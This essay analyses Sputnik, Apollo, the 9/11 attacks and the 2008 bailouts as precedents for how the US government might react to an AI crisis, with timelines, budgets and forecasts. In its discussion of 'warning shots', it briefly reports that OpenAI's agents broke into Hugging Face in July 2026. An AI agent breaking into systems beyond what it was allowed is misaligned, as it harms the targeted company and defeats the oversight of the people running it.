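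The rockets frightened other people. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union could now hit them with nuclear missiles, and Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said so too. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, began planning an investigation on the night of the launch. He saw an issue that mattered to the country and could also help his party and his career. In NASA's account, Eisenhower's greatest mistake was to overlook Sputnik's psychological effect. His attempts to calm people made him look out of touch.

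The reforms came within a year. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) on 7 February 1958 to work on space technology, missile defence and solid rocket fuel, according to DARPA's *ARPA Is Born*. Congress passed the National Aeronautics and Space Act in July, Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act on 2 September, and NASA opened on 1 October. The education act provided cheap loans for undergraduates and three-year fellowships for several thousand graduate students. Funding for the National Science Foundation, which supports university research, tripled right after Sputnik, according to Natural History's *Fellow Traveler*.

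Much of this speed came from using what already existed. McElroy needed only a directive to create ARPA, and NASA inherited three research centres from an older aeronautics agency. The education act began as a bill already before the Senate. Its supporters had faced decades of strong resistance to federal aid for education. After the launch, Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the committee responsible, suggested that the bill might do better as a defence measure, according to the U.S. Senate's *Stewart E. McClure*.

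Sputnik changed the government's organisation much faster than its spending on space, which was modest at first. NASA received $331 million for fiscal year 1959 and $524 million for 1960, and the Pentagon had the larger space budget in both years, according to the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*.

### Kennedy's deadline

When Kennedy took office in January 1961, it was uncertain whether he would even keep NASA as an agency with a large programme of its own, the historian John Logsdon writes in *Planning for a Lunar Journey*. On 12 April the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space. Two days later Kennedy discussed a Moon landing with James Webb, the head of NASA. According to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, Webb told him a landing would cost more than $20 billion, and Kennedy put off the decision.

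Then, on 17 April, Cuban exiles trained by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs, where Fidel Castro's army quickly defeated them. On 20 April, Kennedy sent Vice President Johnson a memo asking for a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". His suggestions included a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon and a Moon landing. The Soviets had larger rockets and would probably win any short race. According to NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, Kennedy concluded from his advisers' review that a landing was very difficult but that the United States had a potential lead there. On 25 May he asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the end of the decade.

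| Step | Date | Time after Sputnik | Time after Gagarin's flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| McElroy creates ARPA | 7 February 1958 | 4 months | – |
| Eisenhower signs the education act | 2 September 1958 | 11 months | – |
| NASA opens | 1 October 1958 | 12 months | – |
| Kennedy proposes the Moon landing | 25 May 1961 | 44 months | 6 weeks |
| Apollo 11 lands | 20 July 1969 | 141 months | 99 months |

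Six weeks is a short lag for a decision of this size, but NASA, which Eisenhower had created after Sputnik, had been preparing for it. According to the Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, earlier studies allowed the agency to tell Kennedy promptly that a landing was feasible. Engineers had also started on the rockets. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* begins its accounts with $57 million in fiscal 1960, nearly all of it for the Saturn launch vehicles that later carried the astronauts.

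Kennedy requested an extra $531 million for the coming fiscal year and $7 billion to $9 billion over the next five. Congress agreed enthusiastically. NASA's budget rose from $964 million in fiscal 1961 to $5.25 billion in 1965, and its share of federal spending peaked at 4.4 per cent in 1966, according to the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*. The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo alone at 2.2 per cent of federal spending in its peak year and 0.4 per cent of GDP, the same share of GDP as the atomic bomb program.

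NASA spent between 80 and 90 per cent of its budget on outside goods and services during the 1960s, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. Between 1960 and the mid-1960s its staff grew from 10,000 to 36,000, while the number of contractors' employees on the programme rose from 36,500 to 376,700. The agency needed engineers and factories quickly, and the aerospace industry and the universities already had them. Webb also used the contracts to build a powerful group of supporters for the programme.

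NASA's administrator, James Webb, expected the sense of crisis to fade before the astronauts landed. In 1963 he gave Congress a projection of more than $35 billion through 1970, well above NASA's original estimate, so that the programme could survive cuts. NASA's budget was later cut, and its share of federal spending fell to 2.3 per cent in 1969, the year of the landing, and to 1 per cent by 1975. Kennedy himself had wavered, and in September 1963 he proposed at the United Nations a joint expedition to the Moon with the Soviet Union.

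### What the two precedents predict

In the Sputnik pattern, a rival's visible success leads the government to create agencies and fund research and education within about a year, even if the president thinks the alarm is exaggerated. If the government repeated its 1958 response for AI, the frontier labs would gain research grants, trained graduates and perhaps a new government customer. In the Apollo pattern, the president sets a public goal with a deadline, Congress openly funds it for several years, and a civilian agency directs private contractors. If the government instead repeated its 1961 approach, the labs would compete for very large contracts. The government did not take over any company in either episode.

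The 2025 paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses Apollo and the Manhattan Project as analogies for a US national project, in which the government takes increasingly direct control of AI development. Apollo is reasonable evidence that Congress would fund such a project, but poor evidence that the government would control the labs, since NASA bought rockets from companies that remained free to work for other customers.

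### The case for an Apollo programme for AGI

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the national security site Lawfare, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue in detail for preferring Apollo. Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, works at RAND, a research organisation, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They were responding to the congressional commission that had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

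Chessen and Martell point out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo took about the same share of GDP, equivalent to around $100 billion a year today, so the choice between them is not about money. The Manhattan Project was secret and military, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced guidance and propulsion systems with many other uses. Chessen and Martell expect AGI to be useful across the whole economy, so they think the country that applies it most widely will gain the most, and that people will apply it only if they trust it. By their count, nuclear power caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet its association with weapons and radiation dramatically slowed its adoption. They fear that a secret military programme would slow the adoption of AI in the same way.

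They also think the United States could lose a race modelled on the Manhattan Project. AI needs enormous data centres and power supplies, and China is very good at building infrastructure. China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and was expanding its electricity generation five times as fast as the United States. They argue that an openly scientific programme would be less likely to provoke a military race.

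Their programme would teach people to use AI and help small businesses adopt it, much as government extension offices have long advised farmers. It would pay for civilian uses such as health care and personalised education, for research that companies neglect, and for safety and security work. It would also collect data for training models, expand nuclear power and conduct diplomacy with China.

The proposal is much broader than Apollo. Kennedy had one goal, and anyone with a television could see whether NASA had met it. The government was also Apollo's customer, as the Congressional Research Service notes, just as it was for the bomb project. A programme with half a dozen aims and millions of private users would have neither advantage. The proposal looks more like the reforms of 1958, with their research grants, scholarships and new institutions. Even Chessen and Martell's personal example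 seems to fit those reforms better. They credit an Apollo-related scholarship for the mathematics degree that Martell's mother completed in 1962, but Kennedy had announced the goal of a Moon landing only the year before, when she was presumably well into her studies.

Apollo's peaceful image also needs some qualification, because Kennedy chose the Moon to beat the Soviet Union. His 1963 offer of a joint mission does support the view that an open civilian race is easier to turn into cooperation than a secret military one. But the essay recommends a large national programme rather than predicting one. Chessen and Martell concede that such a programme might seem unrealistic while the administration was trying to shrink the federal government, which matters a great deal for forecasting.

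The Energy Department's Genesis Mission shows how loosely officials use the Apollo and Manhattan Project analogies. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) reports that Rick Stevens, one of the mission's principal architects, has compared its ambition to Apollo and its urgency to the Manhattan Project. The mission aims to double scientific productivity within ten years. Like Kennedy's 1961 goal of landing on the moon, this goal is public and has a deadline, but people will find it much harder to agree on whether the government has met it.

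### DeepSeek as a test of the Sputnik precedent

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best at what appeared to be a fraction of the cost. Anyone could download its weights. On 27 January shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17 per cent. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", according to the Georgetown research centre CSET. Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, used the same comparison to argue that Congress should invest in AI, The Diplomat (2025) reports. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

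If the response to R1 had followed the Sputnik timeline, the US government would have set up a new defence research agency by late May 2025, passed a major education law by mid-December, and opened a new civilian agency in January 2026. None of this happened. The government did take many other steps on AI, some of which look at first like a response to R1.

| Step | Date | Can R1 explain it? |
|---|---|---|
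| President Biden offers federal land for AI data centres | January 2025 | No, he acted before the release |
| Trump revokes Biden's order on AI safety | 20 January 2025 | No, he had planned it already |
| Trump orders an AI action plan | 23 January 2025 | Very unlikely, since the alarm came four days later |
| Commerce Department blocks sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | April 2025 | Probably |
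| White House agrees large chip sales to the Middle East | May 2025 | At most in part |
| White House publishes the AI Action Plan | July 2025 | It may have influenced the emphasis on China |
| Commerce Department agrees to license H20 sales again | July 2025 | No, this undid the earlier response |
| Trump launches the Genesis Mission | November 2025 | Only as one part of a longer rivalry |
| Trump allows sales of the stronger H200 chip to China | December 2025 | No, this loosened the controls further |

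The administration was already developing its action plan under an order from the week before the DeepSeek market shock, as the law firm Mintz (2025) noted at the time. The plan appeared six months after R1 with the tagline "Winning the Race", so a forecaster could easily mistake it for the American response to DeepSeek. Trump had also announced a $500 billion data centre programme a few days before the crash, but it was privately funded, according to Meyer (2025) in Fortune. SC Media's *DeepSeek rollout prompts White House response to ‘ensure AI dominance’* reported that the White House press secretary promised on 28 January to "ensure AI dominance" but announced no formal plan.

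Only the chip restriction has a close connection to R1. Foreign Policy's *How Profit Beat Out Geopolitics in the AI Race* (2025) attributes the tighter controls to alarm over DeepSeek, and the Washington think tank Brookings says the restricted chip, Nvidia's H20, was behind DeepSeek's breakthrough. Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion, and the Commerce Department reversed the restriction after about three months. Chinese officials then told their own companies not to buy the chip. By December, Trump was willing to let Nvidia sell China the H200 in return for a 25 per cent fee on each sale, according to Fortune (2026). Eisenhower never faced such a choice, because no American company was making money from the Soviet rocket programme.

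In 1957 McClure used Sputnik to promote federal money for education, which he already wanted. Politicians used DeepSeek's R1 model in much the same way. In 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that DeepSeek's success justified the decision to revoke Biden's safety rules. A foreign success may therefore strengthen whichever plan is already popular in Washington, which in January 2025 was deregulation.

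The opposition was also weaker in 2025. Johnson led the Senate majority and chaired a subcommittee that could investigate a president of the other party. Schumer led a minority, and the Republicans who ran both chambers had little reason to embarrass their own president. Some Republicans were not alarmed at all. Senator Mike Rounds said the country was "on the right track", according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*. Nvidia's shares mostly recovered within weeks, which removed the most visible sign of a crisis.

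### Where the comparison fails

China still trailed the United States after DeepSeek released R1. Tim Fist, of the research group Institute for Progress, told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that DeepSeek's best work was comparable to American models from mid-2024, about eight months behind the leaders. He explains in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025) that DeepSeek relied on American chips and research, whereas the Soviets had designed and built Sputnik with their own technology. Because of this dependence, Washington could try to slow DeepSeek by restricting exports, which helps explain the form of its response in 2025. Eisenhower had nothing comparable to withhold from the Soviets.

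The American lead has been narrow by some measures. On a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, and American and Chinese models have traded first place several times since, according to The Next Web (2026). In March 2026 Anthropic's best model was less than 3 per cent ahead of its closest Chinese rival. The United States has a clearer advantage in computing power. As Brookings explains, export controls and limited capital hold back Chinese labs, while American data centres are beginning to draw gigawatts of power.

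Private spending weakens the comparison further, as it does the one with the Manhattan Project. In 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion, according to Brookings. The Planetary Society puts the cost of the entire lunar programme at $338 billion in recent dollars over 13 years, or about $26 billion a year. Federal spending on AI at that rate would add about 4 per cent to what the four companies planned to spend. Matching Apollo's peak share of GDP, around $100 billion a year today, would add about 15 per cent. Alarmed officials would probably achieve more by speeding up permits for power stations or tightening export controls, neither of which requires a new agency.

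The AI race also has no clear endpoint like the first Moon landing. Writing for the think tank CSIS, Yasir Atalan argues in *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that R1 was not a Sputnik moment, partly because AI advances through repeated small improvements, which rivals then copy. People also disagree about what the race is for. In *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), the policy researcher Lennart Heim lists three possible aims: spreading AI through the economy, building robots and creating AGI. Some in Washington do believe in a finish line, because they expect the first country to reach AGI to gain a lasting advantage over all others. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions that assumption. If the assumption is wrong, a president has no obvious goal to announce.

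Sputnik prompted a US response because the Soviet government wanted everyone to know about it. A Chinese lab with a much better model might keep it for its own research, by choice or on government orders. Fist said that even R1 surprised Washington, although DeepSeek had published its research and officials could have known which chips it used. He wants the government to employ a team to predict the abilities of foreign models before their release. If such a team found a secret Chinese lead, the president would learn of it in a classified briefing. The response might then also be secret, more like Roosevelt's reaction to the British report of 1941 than the public uproar of 1957.

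### If China took the lead

None of these differences rules out a real Sputnik moment for AI. Atalan concluded that DeepSeek was not one "yet", but that the next Chinese breakthrough might be. The US could panic even if it keeps its overall lead. Van Atta writes in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* that Sputnik does not look like a particularly significant technical achievement in retrospect, but that its psychological and political impact was massive. Congress acted even though Eisenhower had sensible reasons to stay calm.

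A Chinese model topping a leaderboard is unlikely to provoke a reaction like the one to Sputnik, since Chinese models have already done so at times without provoking one. Sputnik frightened Americans because it seemed to prove that Soviet missiles could reach them. An AI equivalent would have to pose a threat that people could understand without knowing anything about AI, such as a Chinese model breaking into American banks when American labs' models could not keep it out. A strong reaction would also be more likely if the president's opponents controlled Congress, as they did in 1957.

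Suppose this happened on 1 March 2028. If the government moved as quickly as it did after Sputnik, the Pentagon would have a new research agency by early July, and a new civilian agency would open at the end of February 2029. If it moved as quickly as it did with Apollo, the president would announce a national goal by mid-April 2028. The faster response is plausible only if an agency already has plans and early hardware for a project the president can adopt, as NASA did when Kennedy asked. A government without such an agency would have to spend the first year creating one.

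## The attacks of 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of the Islamist group al-Qaeda hijacked four airliners in the United States. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania after passengers confronted the hijackers. The attacks killed 2,977 people, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026). The government had responded to Sputnik, which hurt nobody, mainly with research agencies and scholarships. Within 45 days of the 2001 attacks, it went to war, rescued the airline industry and gave its investigators much wider powers. In the months before the attacks, it had done very little at home, although its own analysts were warning that one was coming.

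### From the attacks to the new laws

President George W. Bush began a video conference with his advisers on the afternoon of the attacks by saying, "We're at war". The CIA's director told him that the early signs all pointed to al-Qaeda. *Wartime*, a chapter in the bipartisan 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, describes these first days almost hour by hour.

| Step | Date | Days after the attacks | Form of intervention |
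|---|---|---|---|
| Bush signs the authorization of military force | 18 September 2001 | 7 | Military force |
| Bush announces a White House homeland security office | 20 September 2001 | 9 | New office |
| Bush signs the airline rescue | 22 September 2001 | 11 | Funding |
| Bush secretly authorizes surveillance without warrants | 4 October 2001 | 23 | Secret presidential order |
| Bush signs the PATRIOT Act | 26 October 2001 | 45 | Compulsory powers |
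| Bush signs the law on federal airport screening | 19 November 2001 | 69 | New agency |
| Bush signs the Homeland Security Act | 25 November 2002 | 440 | New department |
| Bush signs the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act | 26 November 2002 | 441 | Federal guarantee |
| Bush signs the intelligence reform act | 17 December 2004 | 1,193 | New agency |

Congress authorized military force on 14 September, with only one member of either chamber voting against it. The resolution allowed the president to use it against the "nations, organizations, or persons" that he decided had carried out or aided the attacks, or had sheltered those responsible.

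The government turned next to the airlines, which were losing money fast after it grounded all non-emergency civilian aircraft for the first time. A White House group under Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, considered whether to bail them out and limit their liability. The law that Bush signed on day 11 did both. It provided $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, and set up a fund for the victims. The airlines had been responsible for the security checkpoints that the hijackers walked through, so companies involved in the failure were among the first to receive help.

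Under the secret programme, the National Security Agency intercepted some international calls and emails without a court's permission and collected records of Americans' communications in bulk. Telephone companies cooperated. The public learned of the programme only in December 2005, and in 2008 Congress protected the companies from lawsuits over it.

The PATRIOT Act made it easier to tap phones in terrorism cases and removed the legal "wall" that had kept intelligence officers from sharing information with criminal investigators. An early version was drafted less than a week after the attacks. A law passed in November moved airport passenger screening from the airlines' private contractors to a new federal agency, which had a year to hire its own screeners. This was the closest the response came to nationalization. The government took over one job that private companies had done badly but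 left the airlines privately owned.

The remaining laws took much longer. By 14 September, Vice President Dick Cheney had decided to recommend a small White House office, at least at first, because combining the existing agencies into a department looked too difficult. Bush did not propose a department until June 2002. It would absorb 22 agencies, and Congress argued for months over their employees' labour rights. The insurance law also took more than a year to pass, although insurers began excluding terrorism from their policies soon after the attacks.

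Reform of the intelligence agencies came over three years after the attacks, or five months later if the trigger is the 9/11 Commission's report of July 2004. Bush created the National Counterterrorism Center by executive order about a month after that report. In December, Congress put the center into law and created a single director for all the intelligence agencies. A forecaster who says that Washington "reformed itself after 9/11" could therefore mean a lag of nine days or 39 months.

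### The warnings

The CIA had been writing about such an attack for years. On the 25th anniversary of the attacks, the agency released 71 items from the president's daily intelligence briefings. According to the Associated Press' *CIA releases dozens of presidential daily briefs on bin Laden and al-Qaida* (2026), one briefer wrote in September 1998 that al-Qaeda might fly an aircraft packed with explosives into an American city. In December 1998, another reported that members of Osama bin Laden's network had received hijack training.

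The warnings multiplied in 2001. Between Bush's inauguration in January and 10 September, his daily briefings contained more than 40 articles related to bin Laden, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*. On 29 May Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote to his superiors that after the attacks "we will wonder what more we could have done". On 6 August Bush received an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", which mentioned about 70 FBI investigations and activity consistent with preparations for hijackings. Bush told the commission he found the number of investigations heartening. His national security staff did not meet to discuss the article.

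The government responded to threats abroad by closing its embassy in Yemen, moving the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain and helping to launch operations against al-Qaeda cells in 20 countries. At home, the Federal Aviation Administration could have ordered tighter security at checkpoints and on aircraft, but it mostly urged the airlines to "exercise prudence". The FBI's head of counterterrorism later said he wished he had had 500 analysts working on bin Laden instead of two. Two weeks before the attacks, FBI headquarters asked its New York office to look for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the hijackers. The analyst who sent the request marked it "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond.

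These officials are easy to judge too harshly, because the intelligence they had was poor. The CIA now describes its information from those years as "sparse, vague, and imperfect", and the commission broadly agrees. Few of the reports gave a time, place or method, and most pointed to attacks overseas. The commission could not determine whether the summer's most dramatic reports were about the September plot.

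Warnings about foreign targets seem to have led to action because they were more specific than those about domestic ones, and because agencies abroad had what one official called a "playbook", a set of steps to take when a threat arrived. The domestic agencies had no such plan, and nobody told them to write one. More warnings that were just as vague would probably not have helped them.

### Old proposals and a new majority

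The attacks changed what Congress would accept. *The USA PATRIOT Act*, a Justice Department publication, reports that the law passed 98–1 in the Senate and 357–66 in the House. The law's supporters could point to thousands of deaths and a named enemy, and few politicians wanted to be seen slowing the investigation.

Earlier attacks suggest that Congress would not have acted so quickly without both the high death toll and the foreign enemy. The 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* recounts that Islamist extremists exploded a bomb beneath the World Trade Center in February 1993. It killed six people, and Congress passed nothing comparable to the PATRIOT Act. In April 1995 an American who hated the federal government killed 168 people with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City, and Congress took a year to pass an antiterrorism law. Three attacks are too few to prove a rule, but they give forecasters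 a reason not to apply the 45-day lag to every shocking event.

The PATRIOT Act also passed quickly because many of its provisions had been proposed before the attacks. The lawyers James Dempsey and David Cole traced some of the most contested ones to the Reagan administration, according to Global Issues' *The USA PATRIOT Act Was Planned Before 9/11*. Congress rejected those proposals on constitutional grounds and turned down similar ones from the first President Bush. Criminal Legal News calls many of the provisions a "wish list" of police powers and recalls that Senator Joe Biden boasted that the administration had sent Congress "my bill". Biden had pushed for similar powers since the Oklahoma City bombing.

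Both publications oppose the law, but its defenders give much the same account of its origins. The Department of Justice's *USA PATRIOT Act Overview* says that Congress "took existing legal principles and retrofitted them", and stresses that investigators already used many of the tools against drug dealers and organized crime. The text of the law supports this account. Its first section on surveillance adds terrorism offences to the list of crimes that justify a wiretap, a list Congress had already amended in 1996.

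The new department had a similar history. In early 2001 a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman recommended a National Homeland Security Agency that would combine the Coast Guard, the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the federal emergency agency. Representative Mac Thornberry introduced a bill to create it that March, six months before the attacks, but it did not pass. All four became part of the department that Congress approved in 2002.

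Military planners also drew on earlier work. On the evening of 11 September, senior officials returned to a draft directive on al-Qaeda that they had worked on all summer. Bush was soon disappointed to find that the armed forces had no ready plan for defeating al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. The Pentagon took a plan begun in November 2000 and added the possible use of ground troops. Stewart McClure had done much the same with the education bill after Sputnik, and all these cases fit Milton Friedman's view that people with a plan ready have an advantage in a crisis.

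### What the precedent predicts for AI

If the government handles AI as it handled terrorism in 2001, it will do little until a disaster and then take broad powers within weeks. The imaginary alarm of 1 March 2028 about the three electricity grids resembles the briefing of 6 August 2001, because nobody has died. Officials would circulate it and might do little else.

Suppose instead that on 1 March 2028 terrorists use a model to shut down those grids and thousands of people die. On the timetable of 2001, Congress authorizes force by 8 March and rescues the power companies, or perhaps the AI companies, by 12 March. The president secretly orders new surveillance by 24 March. A law grants broad investigative powers on 15 April, and another on 9 May creates a federal agency to do safety checks that the labs had previously done themselves. A department for AI security is not created until May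 2029.

The precedent also suggests that the government will design the new rules to prevent a repeat of the same attack. In 2001 it concentrated on airports and aircraft. IANS's *US panel flags emerging terrorism threats* (2026) reports a warning from Representative Rick Crawford, chair of the House Intelligence Committee, that the next strategic attack may not involve hijacked planes. After an attack on the power grid, officials would probably test models for hacking skills and pay less attention to whether they could help make a biological weapon.

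War powers spread beyond al-Qaeda. On 12 September 2001, Bush's advisers were already considering a paper that called for eliminating terrorism as a threat, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had raised Iraq the night before. A law written to catch terrorists who misuse AI could similarly come to apply to many other users.

Such powers are hard to repeal, even when Congress plans for them to end. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* explains that Congress had set some of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. The Department of Justice asked Congress to make all sixteen permanent. In 2006 Congress did so for fourteen and extended the other two, which it kept renewing until they lapsed in March 2020, more than 18 years after the act passed. The expiry dates gave opponents a chance to fight the provisions, but they won little. The authorization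 of force, which had no expiry date, was still in effect more than twenty years after the attacks.

If drafts written before an attack determine how the government responds, forecasters should read the ones that already exist. The House Intelligence Committee's review of August 2026 makes 20 new recommendations. On AI, the committee urges the intelligence agencies to adopt advanced systems faster, with testing and human oversight, according to 凤凰网's *911事件25年后，美国又嗅到了新威胁* (2026). After an attack, the government might therefore buy more from the AI labs while regulating them more strictly. Another House panel plans to discuss readiness at a hearing on 10 December 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When*. The domestic agencies had no such preparation in 2001, but a hearing does not give them a response plan.

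### How people use the attacks in arguments about AI

Many people mention the attacks when they discuss AI, but few have used the timetable of 2001 in any detail to predict legislation. The best-known recent mention is in the subtitle of *AIpocalypse Now* (September 2026), where the historian Niall Ferguson warns that "the next 9/11, enabled by AI" is coming, along with the next financial crisis, the next pandemic and perhaps a world war. These comparisons concern the damage AI could do, not how quickly Congress would respond to it.

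Ferguson is also sceptical of sudden agreement. He wrote after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower improvement of AI models and several rival executives had backed him. Ferguson jokes that the chance of a rational decision usually falls to zero once everybody is talking about an issue, a remark that suits the autumn of 2001 quite well. He had described the period before a disaster in a June paper for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes one AI race between companies and another between superpowers, neither of them meaningfully regulated. It also describes a US government that had resisted action by the states and left the matter to Congress.

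Other writers use the attacks mainly as a lesson about missed warnings. The political scientist Ben Buchanan told the House Intelligence Committee that AI presents "a similar kind of challenge" to the one the government failed to imagine before 2001. He added that private companies now hold the most important information about AI. Jen Easterly, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, and Philip Bobbitt, who worked on President Clinton's National Security Council, made similar comparisons in the *New York Times*. Bobbitt expects AI to design germs and cyberattacks on infrastructure.

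People who work on AI safety use the term "warning shot" for an incident that reveals a danger before it causes a catastrophe. OpenAI applied it to the July 2026 break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The history of al-Qaeda gives little support to the assumption, made by those who hope for warning shots, that a small disaster can bring about the same political change as a large one. In 1998 the group bombed two American embassies, killing more than 200 people, mostly Kenyans and Tanzanians. The United States responded with missile strikes but made no major change at home.

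In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?* (2026), Sean Lawson rejects the lesson that Buchanan and the others draw. In his view, officials before 2001 had too much imagination and worried about so many exotic threats, especially cyberattacks and biological weapons, that they did not know which to watch. Lawson, who studied some of these threats as an intern in 1999, points to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 but failed in its attempts to use biological weapons because they are hard to make.

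The declassified briefings partly support Lawson. They covered chemical weapons, radioactive "dirty bombs" and, in early 2001, bin Laden's crude experiments with biological agents, as well as hijackings. Lawson's argument about AI is weaker, because Aum failed for lack of skill and the House committee's main worry is that advanced models could supply it. The labs try to block such help, but the committee doubts that their safeguards can keep up. Lawson's history is still a good reason to ask which threat a warning about AI describes and how well the evidence supports it.

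### Pricing the disaster in advance

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Daniel Carpenter, 2026) bases a detailed proposal for AI on the insurance law of 2002. For years the federal government has required insurers to estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost them. Carpenter proposes that the government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

The government collects these estimates because it would share the losses. Under the terms in force since 2020, insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the Treasury helps to pay once the whole industry's losses from an attack pass $200 million. Each insurer first bears a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its premiums from the relevant kinds of insurance in the previous year. Above that the government pays 80 per cent:

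federal payment = 0.8 × (insured loss − deductible)

An insurer with $500 million in premiums has a deductible of $100 million. If an attack costs it $600 million, the government pays $400 million and the insurer $200 million. The programme has an overall cap of $100 billion a year.

For AI, the Treasury could describe an event, such as an AI-run cyberattack that stops hospital computers in ten states for two weeks, and ask each insurer what it would owe. This could turn a vague warning into an estimate of insured losses and a list of victims, and in 2001 the more specific warnings were the ones officials acted on. The exercise would also give Congress a draft ready to use. Carpenter's proposal is therefore one of the few ways to use this precedent before a disaster.

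The estimates would be harder to make than those for terrorism. A truck bomb damages the buildings around it, and an insurer knows which of those it covers. A fault in a popular AI model could affect thousands of customers in every state on the same day, and nobody has decades of claims to consult. Insurers may also have no exposure to report if they stop covering AI. In a CSIS paper, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) warns that they are pulling back, and proposes four policies to build a market for AI insurance. Insurers abandoned terrorism cover after the 2001 attacks, but they are retreating from AI before any comparable disaster. A federal guarantee could therefore come sooner, because businesses may ask for one before a disaster happens.

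### An accident without an enemy

The comparison is weakest for an AI accident. In 2001 the government knew within hours whom to blame. If an AI system that nobody had told to do harm disrupted a hospital network, there might be no enemy. Two laws of the period apply only when there is one. The authorization of force covered only those who had planned, carried out or aided the attacks, or sheltered those who did. The insurance programme covers acts by people who are trying to coerce the public or influence the government, so it would not cover an accident, however costly.

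A lab and its customer might also dispute the cause, with the lab blaming the customer for ignoring the instructions and the customer blaming the model. Outsiders would need records that only the companies hold, as Buchanan's point about private information implies. If the failure killed a dozen people, or cost billions of dollars and killed nobody, the companies' allies in Congress would have time to argue that a new law was premature.

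A harsh response would be even less likely if the lab had a close relationship with the government. An administration that relies on a lab's models for defence or intelligence work has reasons to keep the lab running and protect its reputation. The airlines had no such ties, yet the government gave them money and protection from lawsuits within eleven days of the attacks. That its first response was to help them is a reason to doubt forecasts that it would punish the company behind a disaster.

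Letters containing anthrax, a deadly bacterium, killed five people in the weeks after 11 September. In June 2002, about nine months after the first letters, Congress passed a bioterrorism law that tightened the rules for laboratories handling dangerous germs and put more money into preparing for an attack. The FBI did not name a suspect until 2008. He was a scientist at a government biodefence laboratory and had died before prosecutors could charge him. Congress therefore legislated even though few people had died and the cause was disputed, but the letters arrived when Americans already feared terrorists, and many assumed that al-Qaeda had sent them.

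A deliberate attack would resemble the 2001 attacks in most respects. If a hostile group used AI to black out cities or design a pathogen, the country would again have mass deaths and an enemy, and the existing insurance law could apply. Bobbitt and the House Intelligence Committee have this case in mind. Congress would probably find it as hard to vote against new powers as it did in October 2001, and Congress could aim those powers at the attackers, the company whose model they used, or both.

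Even then, the government might need much longer to identify the attackers. Investigators can take months to trace a cyberattack, and an engineered disease could spread for weeks before doctors realized that somebody had made it. Political pressure would build from the first deaths, but the government could not pass a law against a named enemy until it knew who the enemy was. If the attack of 1 March 2028 remained unexplained until 1 June, the 45-day lag would start in June, and the government would get its new powers in mid-July instead of mid-April.

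## The 2008 bailouts

In the 2008 financial crisis, the US government became the majority owner of AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, and in 2009 it took a majority stake in General Motors. The airlines it rescued in September 2001 had stayed in private hands. President George W. Bush, who began both the AIG and General Motors rescues, did not want the government to own companies. For forecasters, the crisis is the clearest modern case of the US government acquiring large private businesses in peacetime, within days and without having meant to.

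The 2008 financial crisis began with mortgages that American lenders had given to people who could not afford them. Banks had bundled these loans into securities that investors treated as almost risk-free. When borrowers began to default in 2007, nobody could tell which banks would take the losses, so banks grew reluctant to lend to one another.

### One firm at a time

The investment bank Bear Stearns ran out of cash in March 2008. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gave it an emergency loan on 14 March and spent the weekend arranging its sale to JPMorgan Chase, a larger bank. To make the purchase attractive, the Federal Reserve financed about $30 billion of Bear Stearns's riskiest assets, and JPMorgan agreed to cover only about the first $1 billion of any losses on them.

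The government next took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that owned or guaranteed about half of American mortgages. On 7 September their regulator announced that it had put them into conservatorship, a legal status in which a regulator runs a company in place of its directors and shareholders while the business stays open. Congress had strengthened the regulator's powers only in July. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion and received the right to buy 79.9 per cent of its shares for almost nothing.

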